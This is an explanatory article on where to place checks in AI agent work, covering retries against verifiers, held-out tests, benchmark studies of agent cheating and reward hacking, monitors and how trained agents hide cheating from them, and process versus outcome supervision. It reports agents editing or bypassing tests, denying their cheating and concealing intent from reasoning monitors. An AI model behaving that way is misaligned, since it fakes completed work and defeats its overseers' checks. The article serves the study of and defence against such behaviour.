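Suppose an agent can do 70 of 100 tasks properly. If it gets one try at each of the other 30, one or two wrong results pass, and about 2 percent of the accepted work is wrong. With 20 tries at each, about 19 wrong results pass, and 22 percent of the accepted work is wrong. The extra tries raise the pass rate from about 72 to 89 percent, but the agent can't do any more of the tasks properly.

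Real attempts are not independent. An agent that reads why its last attempt failed can tailor the next one to pass, and may need far fewer than 20 tries. Resubmitting unchanged work to a fixed test suite normally achieves nothing, because the same program gets the same verdict. When the verifier is a language model, its verdict may vary from one reading to the next, so resubmitting the same work can be enough to pass.

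A separate final grader catches most of the wrong results that pass the check during the task. Suppose a wrong result has passed that check after 20 tries, and a different grader then examines it once. If this grader also misses 5 percent of wrong work, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first check, about 3 percent of wrong results get through both. If the final grader repeats the same check, 64 percent still get through.

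In the shop, the agent could check its work against the April total as often as it liked, while the owner withheld the totals for the other months. Typing in the correct April total would then achieve little, because March would still include April's orders.

Statisticians have the same difficulty with held-out data, the part of a dataset they keep back to test a finished model. The first test is fair, but if they keep adjusting the model after seeing the result and testing it again on the same data, the score gradually comes to measure how well they have fitted those particular examples.

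*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much competitors can inflate their results on machine learning leaderboards by using the scores from repeated submissions. Suppose a competitor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submits 1,000 such sets of answers, and learns only the total score for each set. The competitor then discards every set that got half or fewer right and takes a majority vote among the rest. By a standard approximation, the vote should get about 71 percent of these questions right, but it would get only 50 percent of new questions right. The vote does better on the original questions because the 1,000 scores together reveal information about their answers.

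Their remedy is to publish a new score only when a submission clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose another method in *The reusable holdout*. It compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added.

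A harness could apply the principle by returning only a pass or a fail, limiting the number of tries, or reporting only clear improvements. The mathematical guarantees would not hold, because they assume the held-out examples are a random sample. A developer chooses software tests by hand, and an agent might read them. Vaguer feedback also makes it harder for an agent to fix its work honestly. It is simpler to give full feedback from one set of tests and keep another set only for the final grade.

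### Full marks on the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible and held-out test scores differ when agents build whole programs. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test checks one feature, such as joining two tables in a database. The held-out tests combine features, as real use would, but require nothing outside the specification. The researchers call the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate the "reward hacking gap".

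Agents almost always scored near full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests with each of the three methods the researchers used to choose which version of the program to improve next. The gap was larger for weaker models than for stronger ones, although their visible scores were nearly the same.

The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives about 27 points and specifies that this is growth in the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grew. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size is only a rough guide to the gap. The fit has an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be perfect, and larger programs differ from smaller ones in much more than length.

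The term "reward hacking" is also too strong for most of what the researchers found. They inspected representative programs and concluded that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. This is the same kind of fault as in the example of prices in cents and euros.

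Visible scores can also lead the harness to discard honest work. On a task to build a C compiler, Codex produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The harness selected the second program because it compared only visible scores. The held-out tests would have identified the better program, but they would no longer be held out if the harness used them repeatedly to choose between programs.

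The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with more rounds of work in an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in their paper. Agents repeatedly tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of each program alone, while the hidden score measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks improved on the visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share improved on the hidden score, and after 100 steps the difference was 57.8 points. The agents, tasks and checks were the same at both points, so this is reasonable evidence that longer optimisation against a narrow check widens the gap, though it doesn't compare early checks with late ones.

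Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones gave mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points when the researchers added visible tests that combined features. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points, which they attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. Better tests seem to help when the agent can build the right thing but lacks a signal to do so.

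Human supervision doesn't remove the gap between visible and held-out scores either. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision to pass a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 points for autonomous agents using one search method on the same task. The supervised compiler failed mainly by accepting invalid programs, which the original suite didn't include. About half of the held-out tests came from that suite, so the comparison probably makes the supervised compiler look better than it should.

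### Reviews, reminders and monitors

A harness can check how the agent is getting its results as well as whether they pass. In the graphics chip study, Zhao and colleagues added a step in which the agent reviewed its own changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. They also tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing. The table gives the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving the hidden one.

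| When the agent reviewed its work | Graphics chip programs | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A review at 15 percent of steps helped a lot while reviews at 10 and 20 percent did nothing, which is hard to explain. The runs probably vary more than the averages suggest. Reviewing after every improvement seems sensible, since a sudden jump in the score may be a sign of a shortcut. It did best on the graphics chip programs and worst on ALE-Bench, though the ALE-Bench result is based on only ten problems. The measure also counts honest improvements that were too narrow to help in real use, which an agent looking for cheating would have no reason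 to flag.

An agent may be a poor judge of its own conduct. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules. CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them.

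Plain instructions can reduce cheating more than such reviews do. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues added a sentence to the original prompts, and the average scores across the ten categories changed as follows (a higher score means more cheating).

| Sentence added | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
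| "Don't cheat!" | 58.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

The agents read these sentences at the start. A harness could repeat them after a failed check, when the temptation is probably greatest, but the experiment didn't include that. Suspicion of being watched doesn't seem to deter agents either. The cheating rate was 74.6 percent in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty, compared with 62.3 percent in the rest. Agents that find the planted opportunity have both more reason to be suspicious and more chance to cheat, so the suspicion itself may have had no effect.

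A separate monitor doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to read transcripts in which agents had cheated. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the longer SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had given plausible reasons for following a faulty test, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitors accepted those reasons.

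These monitors read finished runs. A live monitor would also have to deal with retries. Suppose it catches 60 percent of attempts to cheat. If the harness blocks each attempt it catches and lets the agent carry on, three independent attempts give the agent a 78 percent chance of getting at least one past the monitor. If the harness ends the run at the first detection, the chance is 40 percent. Ending the run makes false alarms more harmful, so the harness might instead pause it for a person to review.

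A model may also game the monitor. Mantas Mazeika, a *CheatBench* researcher, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that when models know about a monitor, evading it can be the most efficient way to obtain a reward. He was describing what models may learn in training, but a trained model could also evade monitors during a task.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

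When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, because they had relied on the tests to learn what the program should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. It also stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

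Large projects make this trade-off harder. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks, such as rebuilding a large program in another programming language. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They argue that hiding every test would require unnaturally detailed instructions, because agents would lack the feedback that engineers normally rely on. Most of the tasks therefore include visible checks that the agent can use freely, and the final score depends on stricter hidden ones.

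Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs, five for each task under each of 13 combinations of model and harness. They used a language model to help read the full record of each run and rate how suspicious it was. In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier. In 10.2 percent, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass, but none of those runs earned a reward.

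Bypass rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26 percent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. The harness may matter too. In a smaller analysis of failed runs, cheating accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5.5's failures in one harness and 24 percent in another. Phan and colleagues also found a large difference between harnesses for Muse Spark 1.3, whose average cheating rate was 41.6 percent in its developer's harness and 96.6 percent in a general one.

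The zero result is good evidence that the defences worked. These included hidden tests, checks that the agent had not tampered with the testing software, and attempts by other agents to break each task before release. But the audit could recognise a bypass only if it left a trace in the record or set off one of the defences. An agent that quietly fitted its program to the visible tests might have gone undetected. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

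The audit also found 47 runs in which the agent took a step towards an exploit without submitting a clear bypass. If the agent abandoned or reversed the attempt, the final grade showed only an ordinary failure. A check during the run could have found the attempt.

A check during the task could also have come at a useful moment. In one run, the agent decided after about 25 steps that it couldn't do the task honestly and began to plan a bypass. In another, it did a lot of honest work before turning to a shortcut after about 1,500 steps. Either agent might have stayed on the task if it had been required to report its progress and allowed to say honestly what was unfinished. Desai and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that the exploits they recorded used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, which gives an agent that is short of time another reason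 to switch.

### An experiment that varies only the timing

*SpecBench*, *SWE-Marathon*, *ImpossibleBench* and *CheatBench* do not show whether moving a check from the end of a task to the middle changes how often agents cheat. None of them placed the same checks at different points in a run and then compared cheating on a separate final grade.

Such an experiment would use one harness, one set of models and one checker throughout. Researchers could randomly assign each run to one of these conditions:

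- **Checks between steps.** The checker examines the work at, say, five points, and the agent receives each result before it continues.
- **Checks at the end.** The checker examines the work five times after the agent first tries to finish, and the agent can make repairs after each result.
- **Silent checks.** The checker runs at the same five points as in the first condition, but the agent never learns the results.

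In every condition, the agents would know the same things about the checker and have the same number of steps and amount of time. The first two conditions would also give them equal numbers of results and chances to repair their work, so a difference between the two would come from timing. Comparing them with the silent condition would show how much any feedback matters.

A grader that the agents can't see or access would then score all the work. Half of the tasks could be solvable, with held-out tests like those in *SpecBench*. The other half could contain contradictory checks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where passing the visible checks proves that an agent cheated. Researchers would also need to read the full records to find attempts that the agents abandoned.

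Each condition would need about 1,400 independent runs on the impossible tasks to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 33 to 38 percent, the size of the feedback effect in *ImpossibleBench*. Four models attempting its 349 altered SWE-bench tasks once per condition would supply 1,396. The researchers should report both the cheating rates and how many solvable tasks the agents completed, since a design can reduce cheating simply by making agents give up sooner.

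## What changes when the checks also supply the training reward?

A check during a task normally affects only that task. If a developer also uses its result as a training reward, training changes the model so that whatever behaviour earned the reward becomes more likely in later tasks. This includes behaviour that passed the check without doing the job.

Outcome supervision rewards only the final result and process supervision rewards individual steps, but in both, the scores often arrive after the run has ended. Most of the studies below therefore vary what the verifier judges, and few vary when it judges.

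If the shop's agent delivers a wrong table, outcome supervision makes all five of its steps less likely, although only step 2 was wrong. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the *credit assignment problem*. Training can solve it by averaging over many attempts. Suppose the agent reads the dates correctly in half of its attempts, and a correct reading leads to a correct table 60 percent of the time. A wrong reading still leads to a correct table 10 percent of the time, when the file contains no ambiguous dates. Training will gradually favour the correct reading, even though nobody has judged step 2. Opening the file precedes both good and bad tables, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel out.

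Final grades give the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem gets the same grade. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns credit according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, so equal grades earn no credit. If the success rate is *p* and the model makes *G* attempts, the probability that all the grades are the same is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For a success rate of 5 percent and eight attempts, that is 66 percent, nearly always because all eight failed. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model failed every sampled attempt on 45.6 percent of the problems in the MATH collection and 82.9 percent in a harder collection. After a full pass of training, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 percent.

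### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. In the outcome version, the researchers repeatedly had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the correct answer. In the process version, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

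They also trained two kinds of verifier. An *outcome reward model* predicts after each step whether the solution will reach the correct answer. A *process reward model* predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and they trained it on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a verifier's scores. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, using 200 problems for each model.

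| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
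| Written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one that had learned from final answers more often reached a correct answer by faulty steps. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was bad, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

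The size of the reasoning gap is uncertain. The 19.8 percent figure is the average of 7.9 percent, if both raters had to see a fault, and 31.7 percent, if one was enough. For the other model, the range was 4.8 to 18.0 percent. One model also learned by trial and error and the other by imitation, so the comparison does not isolate a single difference.

The models in the last two rows both started from the written solutions and then trained against a verifier, and their results hardly differ. Uesato and colleagues found a surprising reason for this. Although the outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, its predictions agreed with the human labels for steps 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that maths may be a special case, since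 faulty steps there seldom lead to correct answers. In customer service, by contrast, an agent can get a good rating by manipulating the customer.

Sound reasoning also made the verifier more useful. When models could decline to answer the 30 percent of problems on which the verifier was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for models that learned from written solutions, but only threefold for one that learned from final answers.

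In one of the early experiments, the final error rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher when a verifier chose the best candidate after every step than when it chose among finished solutions.

On harder problems, process supervision improved the answers as well. In 2023, researchers compared the two approaches on MATH, and process supervision did significantly better, with the process-supervised model solving 78 percent of a representative subset of the test problems. The improvement took a lot of human work. PRM800K, the dataset they released, contains 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Uesato and colleagues' outcome version needed only the final number for each problem, one to four tokens long.

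### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how much a final result can reveal about an early step. Take a task with *H* steps, and suppose step *t* was either good or bad. Let Δ² measure how much this changes the likely state of the work just after step *t*, with zero meaning no change. Later steps blur the difference, because good work can go wrong and bad work can recover. If at most a fraction *η* of the difference survives each step, the final result retains at most

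*η*ᴴ⁻ᵗ × Δ²

To tell a good step *t* from a bad one, a developer needs at least about 1/(*η*ᴴ⁻ᵗ × Δ²) graded runs. Turned round, this gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which *n* graded runs can still reveal whether a step was good:

critical horizon ≈ ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/*η*)

Suppose every later step has a 3.9 percent chance of turning good work bad or bad work good, which makes *η* 0.85. After 49 such steps, the work is good 50.9 percent of the time if it started out good and 49.1 percent of the time if it started out bad. A developer would need thousands of results to notice the difference.

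Emadi's main example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If *η* is 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the final test can't assess the earliest stages. Emadi concludes that the factory then needs at least one checkpoint. If *η* is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, and Emadi concludes that the final test is enough.

Both conclusions are a little too firm. By the simplified formula, the factory in the first case could also skip the checkpoint if it tested about 14,000 wafers instead of 10,000. In the second case, the formula gives only a minimum number of tests. Emadi constructs an example in which this minimum is enough, but real stages may lose information faster than *η* implies.

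The exponential growth matters much more in longer processes. The table applies the same formula, with *η* = 0.85, to the stage hardest to assess. It assumes that a checkpoint is as informative about the stages before it as the final test is.

| Stages | Checkpoint | Longest distance to the next check | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 49 stages | About 14,000 |
| 50 | After stage 10 | 39 stages | About 2,800 |
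| 50 | After stage 25 | 24 stages | About 250 |
| 100 | None | 99 stages | About 49 million |

The checkpoint after stage 25 works best because it minimises the longest distance. Emadi proves more generally that when all stages lose information at the same rate, evenly spaced checkpoints minimise the number of tests needed for the hardest stage. When the rates differ, the best schedule puts each checkpoint as far from the previous one as a fixed limit on information loss allows, so checkpoints are closer together where information is lost fastest. To keep the number of tests manageable, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. These results concern what a developer can learn from many runs. The best interval for checking a live run depends instead on the resources needed to run the checks and redo work.

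Retrying from the same point doesn't remove the problem, because the retries tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, any number of retries is worth at most about ten independent ones.

### When final results are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more optimistic about final results. They assume that the total score for a run is the sum of hidden scores for its steps, so a developer can look for a scoring rule whose sums match the known totals. In the same way, a shopper can work out individual prices from receipts that show only totals. If bread and milk together cost 3 euros, bread and eggs cost 5, and milk and eggs cost 4, then bread costs 2, milk 1 and eggs 3.

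Their method uses half of the graded runs to estimate the scoring rule. It then fills in the missing step scores for the other half and passes these runs to any algorithm designed for process supervision. For *N* graded runs, the estimated rule misjudges the agent's expected total score by at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × ln(*R*/*δ*) / *N*)

Here *R* is the number of scoring rules under consideration, *δ* is the chance that the bound fails, and *C* measures coverage. *C* is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the agent under evaluation would take an action in a situation to how often the recorded runs contain that action in that situation. If *C* stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many runs for the same accuracy. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential growth in Emadi's model.

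The result is an advance because *C* depends on single actions rather than whole paths. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two options at random at each of 50 steps, and the new agent always takes the first. The new agent's path would appear in only about one in 10¹⁵ recorded runs, so an analysis that required coverage of whole paths would be impractical. But each of its actions appears in half of the runs, so *C* is only 2, provided the choices don't affect which situations come next. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm, not a lack of information in the final results.

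The two theories differ mainly in whether coverage stays bounded. Emadi places the critical horizon outside Jia and colleagues' setting because coverage in the critical-horizon setting gets exponentially worse as the task gets longer.

This can happen, for example, when an agent must get every step right. If the recorded agent gets each step right 85 percent of the time, only about one run in 3,400 is still free of errors after 50 steps. A perfect agent's runs would all be free of errors at that point, so *C* is about 3,400. For 100 steps, *C* is about 11 million. If the recorded agent is right 99 percent of the time, *C* is only 2.7 after 100 steps. Final results may therefore be enough to improve an agent that already succeeds fairly often, even on long tasks, but an agent that almost never succeeds needs some judgement of its steps or easier tasks to start with.

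The theories also address different questions. Emadi asks whether final results can show that a particular step was wrong, and Jia and colleagues ask whether those results are enough to train an agent that scores well. A step that hardly affects the result is hard to judge from it, but also matters little to the score. The step may still matter a great deal to the customer, as the bank's required disclosures do.

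### How a model can game step rewards

Step rewards create new ways to earn a reward without doing the task. Suppose an agent earns one point for every correct step in a proof. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it earns 99 points on average for a 100-step proof, although most such proofs contain an error. Emadi warns that training on the sum of step rewards produces work that is mostly correct but still invalid. The agent could also earn points by adding steps that are true but useless.

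Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can also mislead, although it seems safer. Suppose the shop's agent can either guess the date format, which leads to a correct table 80 percent of the time, or open the export program's manual. It currently applies the manual correctly half of the time, and when it does, the table is always correct. Each route takes two steps. Guessing earns 0.8 for each step, a total of 1.6. Opening the manual and applying it correctly earns 0.5 and then 1, a total of 1.5. The reward therefore favours guessing, even though applying the manual correctly is more likely to produce a correct table.

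Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the *advantage*, the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it, avoids this. If the agent now chooses each route half the time, its chance of success at the start is 65 percent. Guessing earns +0.15 and then 0. Opening the manual earns −0.15, and applying it correctly earns +0.5, for a total of 0.35. These rewards add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so the agent can't collect extra reward by staying in a promising position.

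The step scores usually come from a process reward model, which can also make mistakes. When Agrawal and colleagues trained models to maximise a process reward model's combined score for each solution, that score rose but the rate of correct answers stayed flat. They also found that these scores tracked correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions scored low. Process reward models are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where final results also help least.

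A program that compares an answer with the known one or runs a set of tests is harder to game than a learned judge. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, learned through large-scale training on rewards from such programs. Bhat (2026) points out in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this removes a learned judge that the model could game. It does not remove faults in the tests or solve the credit assignment problem.

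### Adding step judgements to a reliable final reward

VeriGate uses a process reward model only when the final check gives no guidance. The model being trained attempts each problem several times. If some attempts pass and others fail, training uses only those verdicts, as in ordinary GRPO. If all of them fail, the process reward model scores the steps, and each step's reward is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The method then trains the model towards steps whose sums are above the average for that problem.

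Because the comparison is relative, the model gains nothing from a trick that raises all of these sums for a problem by the same amount, but a trick that works for only some attempts still gives those attempts an advantage. Longer solutions can also get larger sums. By the published formula, the first step of a solution with eight steps that score 0.6 each gets 4.8, while the first step of one with four steps that score 0.8 each gets 3.2. The restriction to problems where every attempt failed limits the damage. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 percent for one with 7 billion, with less reward hacking than when they trained on the process reward model's combined scores.

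Bhat removes the learned judge from the steps as well. The method, PLVR, builds a program around a language model from small components, each with a contract that its output must satisfy. For instance, a tool call must name a tool that exists, and text taken from the input must match it word for word. When the result is wrong, the method works backwards from the required output to find what each earlier component should have produced. The base model doesn't change, so the rewards shape the program and its components.

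Base models of about 30 billion parameters using PLVR scored an average of 27.8 points higher on a coding benchmark and τ²-bench than models trained by reinforcement learning with a matched budget. This is weak evidence about step checks alone, because PLVR also adds a program structure and several specialised models. When Bhat replaced the guided search for programs with random sampling under the same type rules, the median program's score fell from 65.6 to 17.5 percent, so much of the gain came from the search. The results come from the company that developed the method. Contracts also cover only what a program can check.

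A third approach trains the checker on final results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TIPS. A model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final result is correct. It earns a reward only if that prediction is right. Since checking the steps helps it predict the result, training should improve the step labels too.

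The training worked well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 graded solutions. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3 without special training, while the older o1-mini scored 87.9. Written reasoning was essential. A related model's step score rose by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning and by 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

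On agent tasks, the first model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they leave something out or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step. One older model also learned a shortcut. Its predictions of final results kept improving while its step labels got worse, so a developer who watched only the rewarded score would have missed the decline.

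Fan and colleagues tested TIPS as a checker of finished work. Its high score doesn't show that it would stay accurate if another model were trained with its judgments as the reward.

### Rewarding approval instead of later results

Even a reward for every step can encourage long-range gaming if the rewards depend on what happens later. Suppose the shop's agent first chooses a test for its date function and then writes the function. With a thorough test, the finished function passes 60 percent of the time. With a test that uses only dates after the 12th of the month, it passes 95 percent of the time, because a function that confuses days and months still handles those dates. An agent trained on the final pass or fail will learn to prefer the weak test.

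Splitting the final reward into advantages doesn't help, because the weak test raises the chance of a pass and so earns a large advantage. The same applies to any process reward model that learns its step scores from a final grader the agent can game.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer judges how well each step is likely to turn out, and the agent learns only from that immediate judgement, not from the step's later results.

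In the example, an overseer who noticed the weakness might give the thorough test 0.8 and the weak one 0.3, and the agent would learn to write thorough tests. If the overseer didn't notice and gave both tests 0.6, the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The 95 percent pass rate would come too late to affect the reward for choosing the test. The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as the trick doesn't look better than honest work.

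Adding approval to the ordinary reward would not be enough. If the overseer gave both tests an approval score of 0.6 and the agent also received credit for the final result, the weak test would still earn more on average (1.55, compared with 1.2 for the thorough one).

Uesato and colleagues made the same argument about *tampering*, in which an agent corrupts its own feedback. An assistant that learns from total user satisfaction could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant may still influence them, but it gets no reward for the effect on later ratings. They presented this as an argument that experiments had yet to confirm, and a model solving their maths problems had no opportunity to tamper.

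The protection is limited, because an agent can still mislead the overseer about the step under review, for example by describing a weak test as thorough. Some of the long-range incentive also returns if the overseer gives a kind of step higher approval after seeing that it led to high scores.

The agent may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. If an unusual step would lead to success 90 percent of the time but the overseer scores it 0.4, training will discourage it. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a developer can reward a chip layout for its power use and area without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision requires an expert. The loss in performance therefore depends on how well the overseer can predict which steps will work.

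### Penalising suspicious reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a check became much less useful once it supplied part of the reward. The agent had to make all the tests pass in a partly written program. It wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and often openly stated plans to cheat. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught far more cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions.

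The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. In one run without the penalty, the agent planned in its reasoning to skip every test, and then did so. In a run with the penalty, the agent discussed possible repairs in its reasoning, then replaced a test's check with a line that did nothing.

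The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, so a monitor that also read the code could have caught that change. OpenAI still recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and advises extreme caution with light pressure, because developers will find it hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent.

Training against a monitor can reduce cheating and still make the monitor's reports less trustworthy. In an invented example, an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor catches 18. The other 82 runs pass, and 2 of them (2.4 percent) contain cheating. Training with a penalty for detected cheating then makes the agent work honestly in 9 of the 18 runs and hide its cheating in the other 9. The agent now cheats in only 11 runs, but all 100 pass the monitor, so 11 percent of passing runs contain cheating. The catch rate that the developer measured before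 training no longer applies, because the agent's behaviour has changed while the monitor has stayed the same.

A check that only informs the developer doesn't push the model towards behaviour that the check misses. During the same training, OpenAI's monitoring showed two exploits spreading to nearly all the training environments. The researchers fixed the bugs that allowed the exploits, and the cheating rate dropped. They used the monitor to improve the tasks and left the agent's reasoning out of the reward.

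Even without penalizing flagged runs, a developer can end up favoring cheating that the monitor misses. If the developer deletes flagged runs from the training data, the model learns from the runs that passed, including any with hidden cheating. Choosing between trained models by their monitor scores has a similar effect, though a much weaker one if there are only a few models. A second monitor not used in training or selection would give a fairer estimate of how much cheating remains, as held-out tests do for code.

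## What does it cost to build checks into the loop?

A check between steps usually takes more work to build than a check on the finished result. The developer has to decide what half-finished work should look like, and the harness has to be able to return to an earlier state if the work fails the check. Each run also takes more computing and time, and sometimes a person's attention, even when nothing is wrong.

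### What the developer has to build

The table lists seven jobs, using a check on the shop's date function as the example.

| Job | In the shop | When the work arises |
|---|---|---|
| State what a correct intermediate result is | 03/04/2026 must come out as 3 April | Once |
| Make the check fast and repeatable | Try ten fixed dates instead of the whole export | Once, plus computing in each run |
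| Return a useful error message | "Expected 3 April, got 4 March" instead of "test failed" | Once, plus tokens in each run |
| Save and restore the work | Keep a copy of the program from before step 2 | Once per harness, plus storage in each run |
| Limit retries | Ask the owner after three failures | Once |
| Handle unreliable tests | Repeat a failed test before sending the agent back | Whenever tests misfire |
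| Maintain the check | Update it when the export format changes | For as long as the check runs |

The first job often requires knowledge that isn't built into any general tool. Anthropic's example is a rule against database changes that delete a column without a step to handle its data. A project's own check can catch such a change, which an ordinary linter would miss.

Making tests repeatable can take a lot of work. To run the tests of seven Python projects for *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 43 separate environments, because each version of a project depends on particular versions of other software. Even then, the known correct repair passed on only 78 of 106 tasks, mostly because some tests needed network access. A gate that relied on these environments would have rejected correct work on about a quarter of the tasks. Yang and colleagues could drop those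 tasks from their study, but a company would still need to check the code they involve.

A check can also contain bugs. Yang and colleagues' scoring at first missed changes that an agent had staged (marked for its next commit), so it treated some real repairs as empty and understated some models' success rates by up to 7 points. After they fixed the bug, the apparent gain from one of their rules shrank from 1.3 points to 0.3.

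Error messages have to be informative but short. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, found that agents sometimes repeat a test because its output was cut off or unclear. But when the researchers gave agents a code search tool whose answers were several times longer than ordinary search results, the cost per task rose by up to 28 percent. A harness that returns the full log of a test suite could raise costs in the same way.

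Claude Code limits retries for single actions as well as for completion gates. In its auto mode, a separate classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the reason for each block and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

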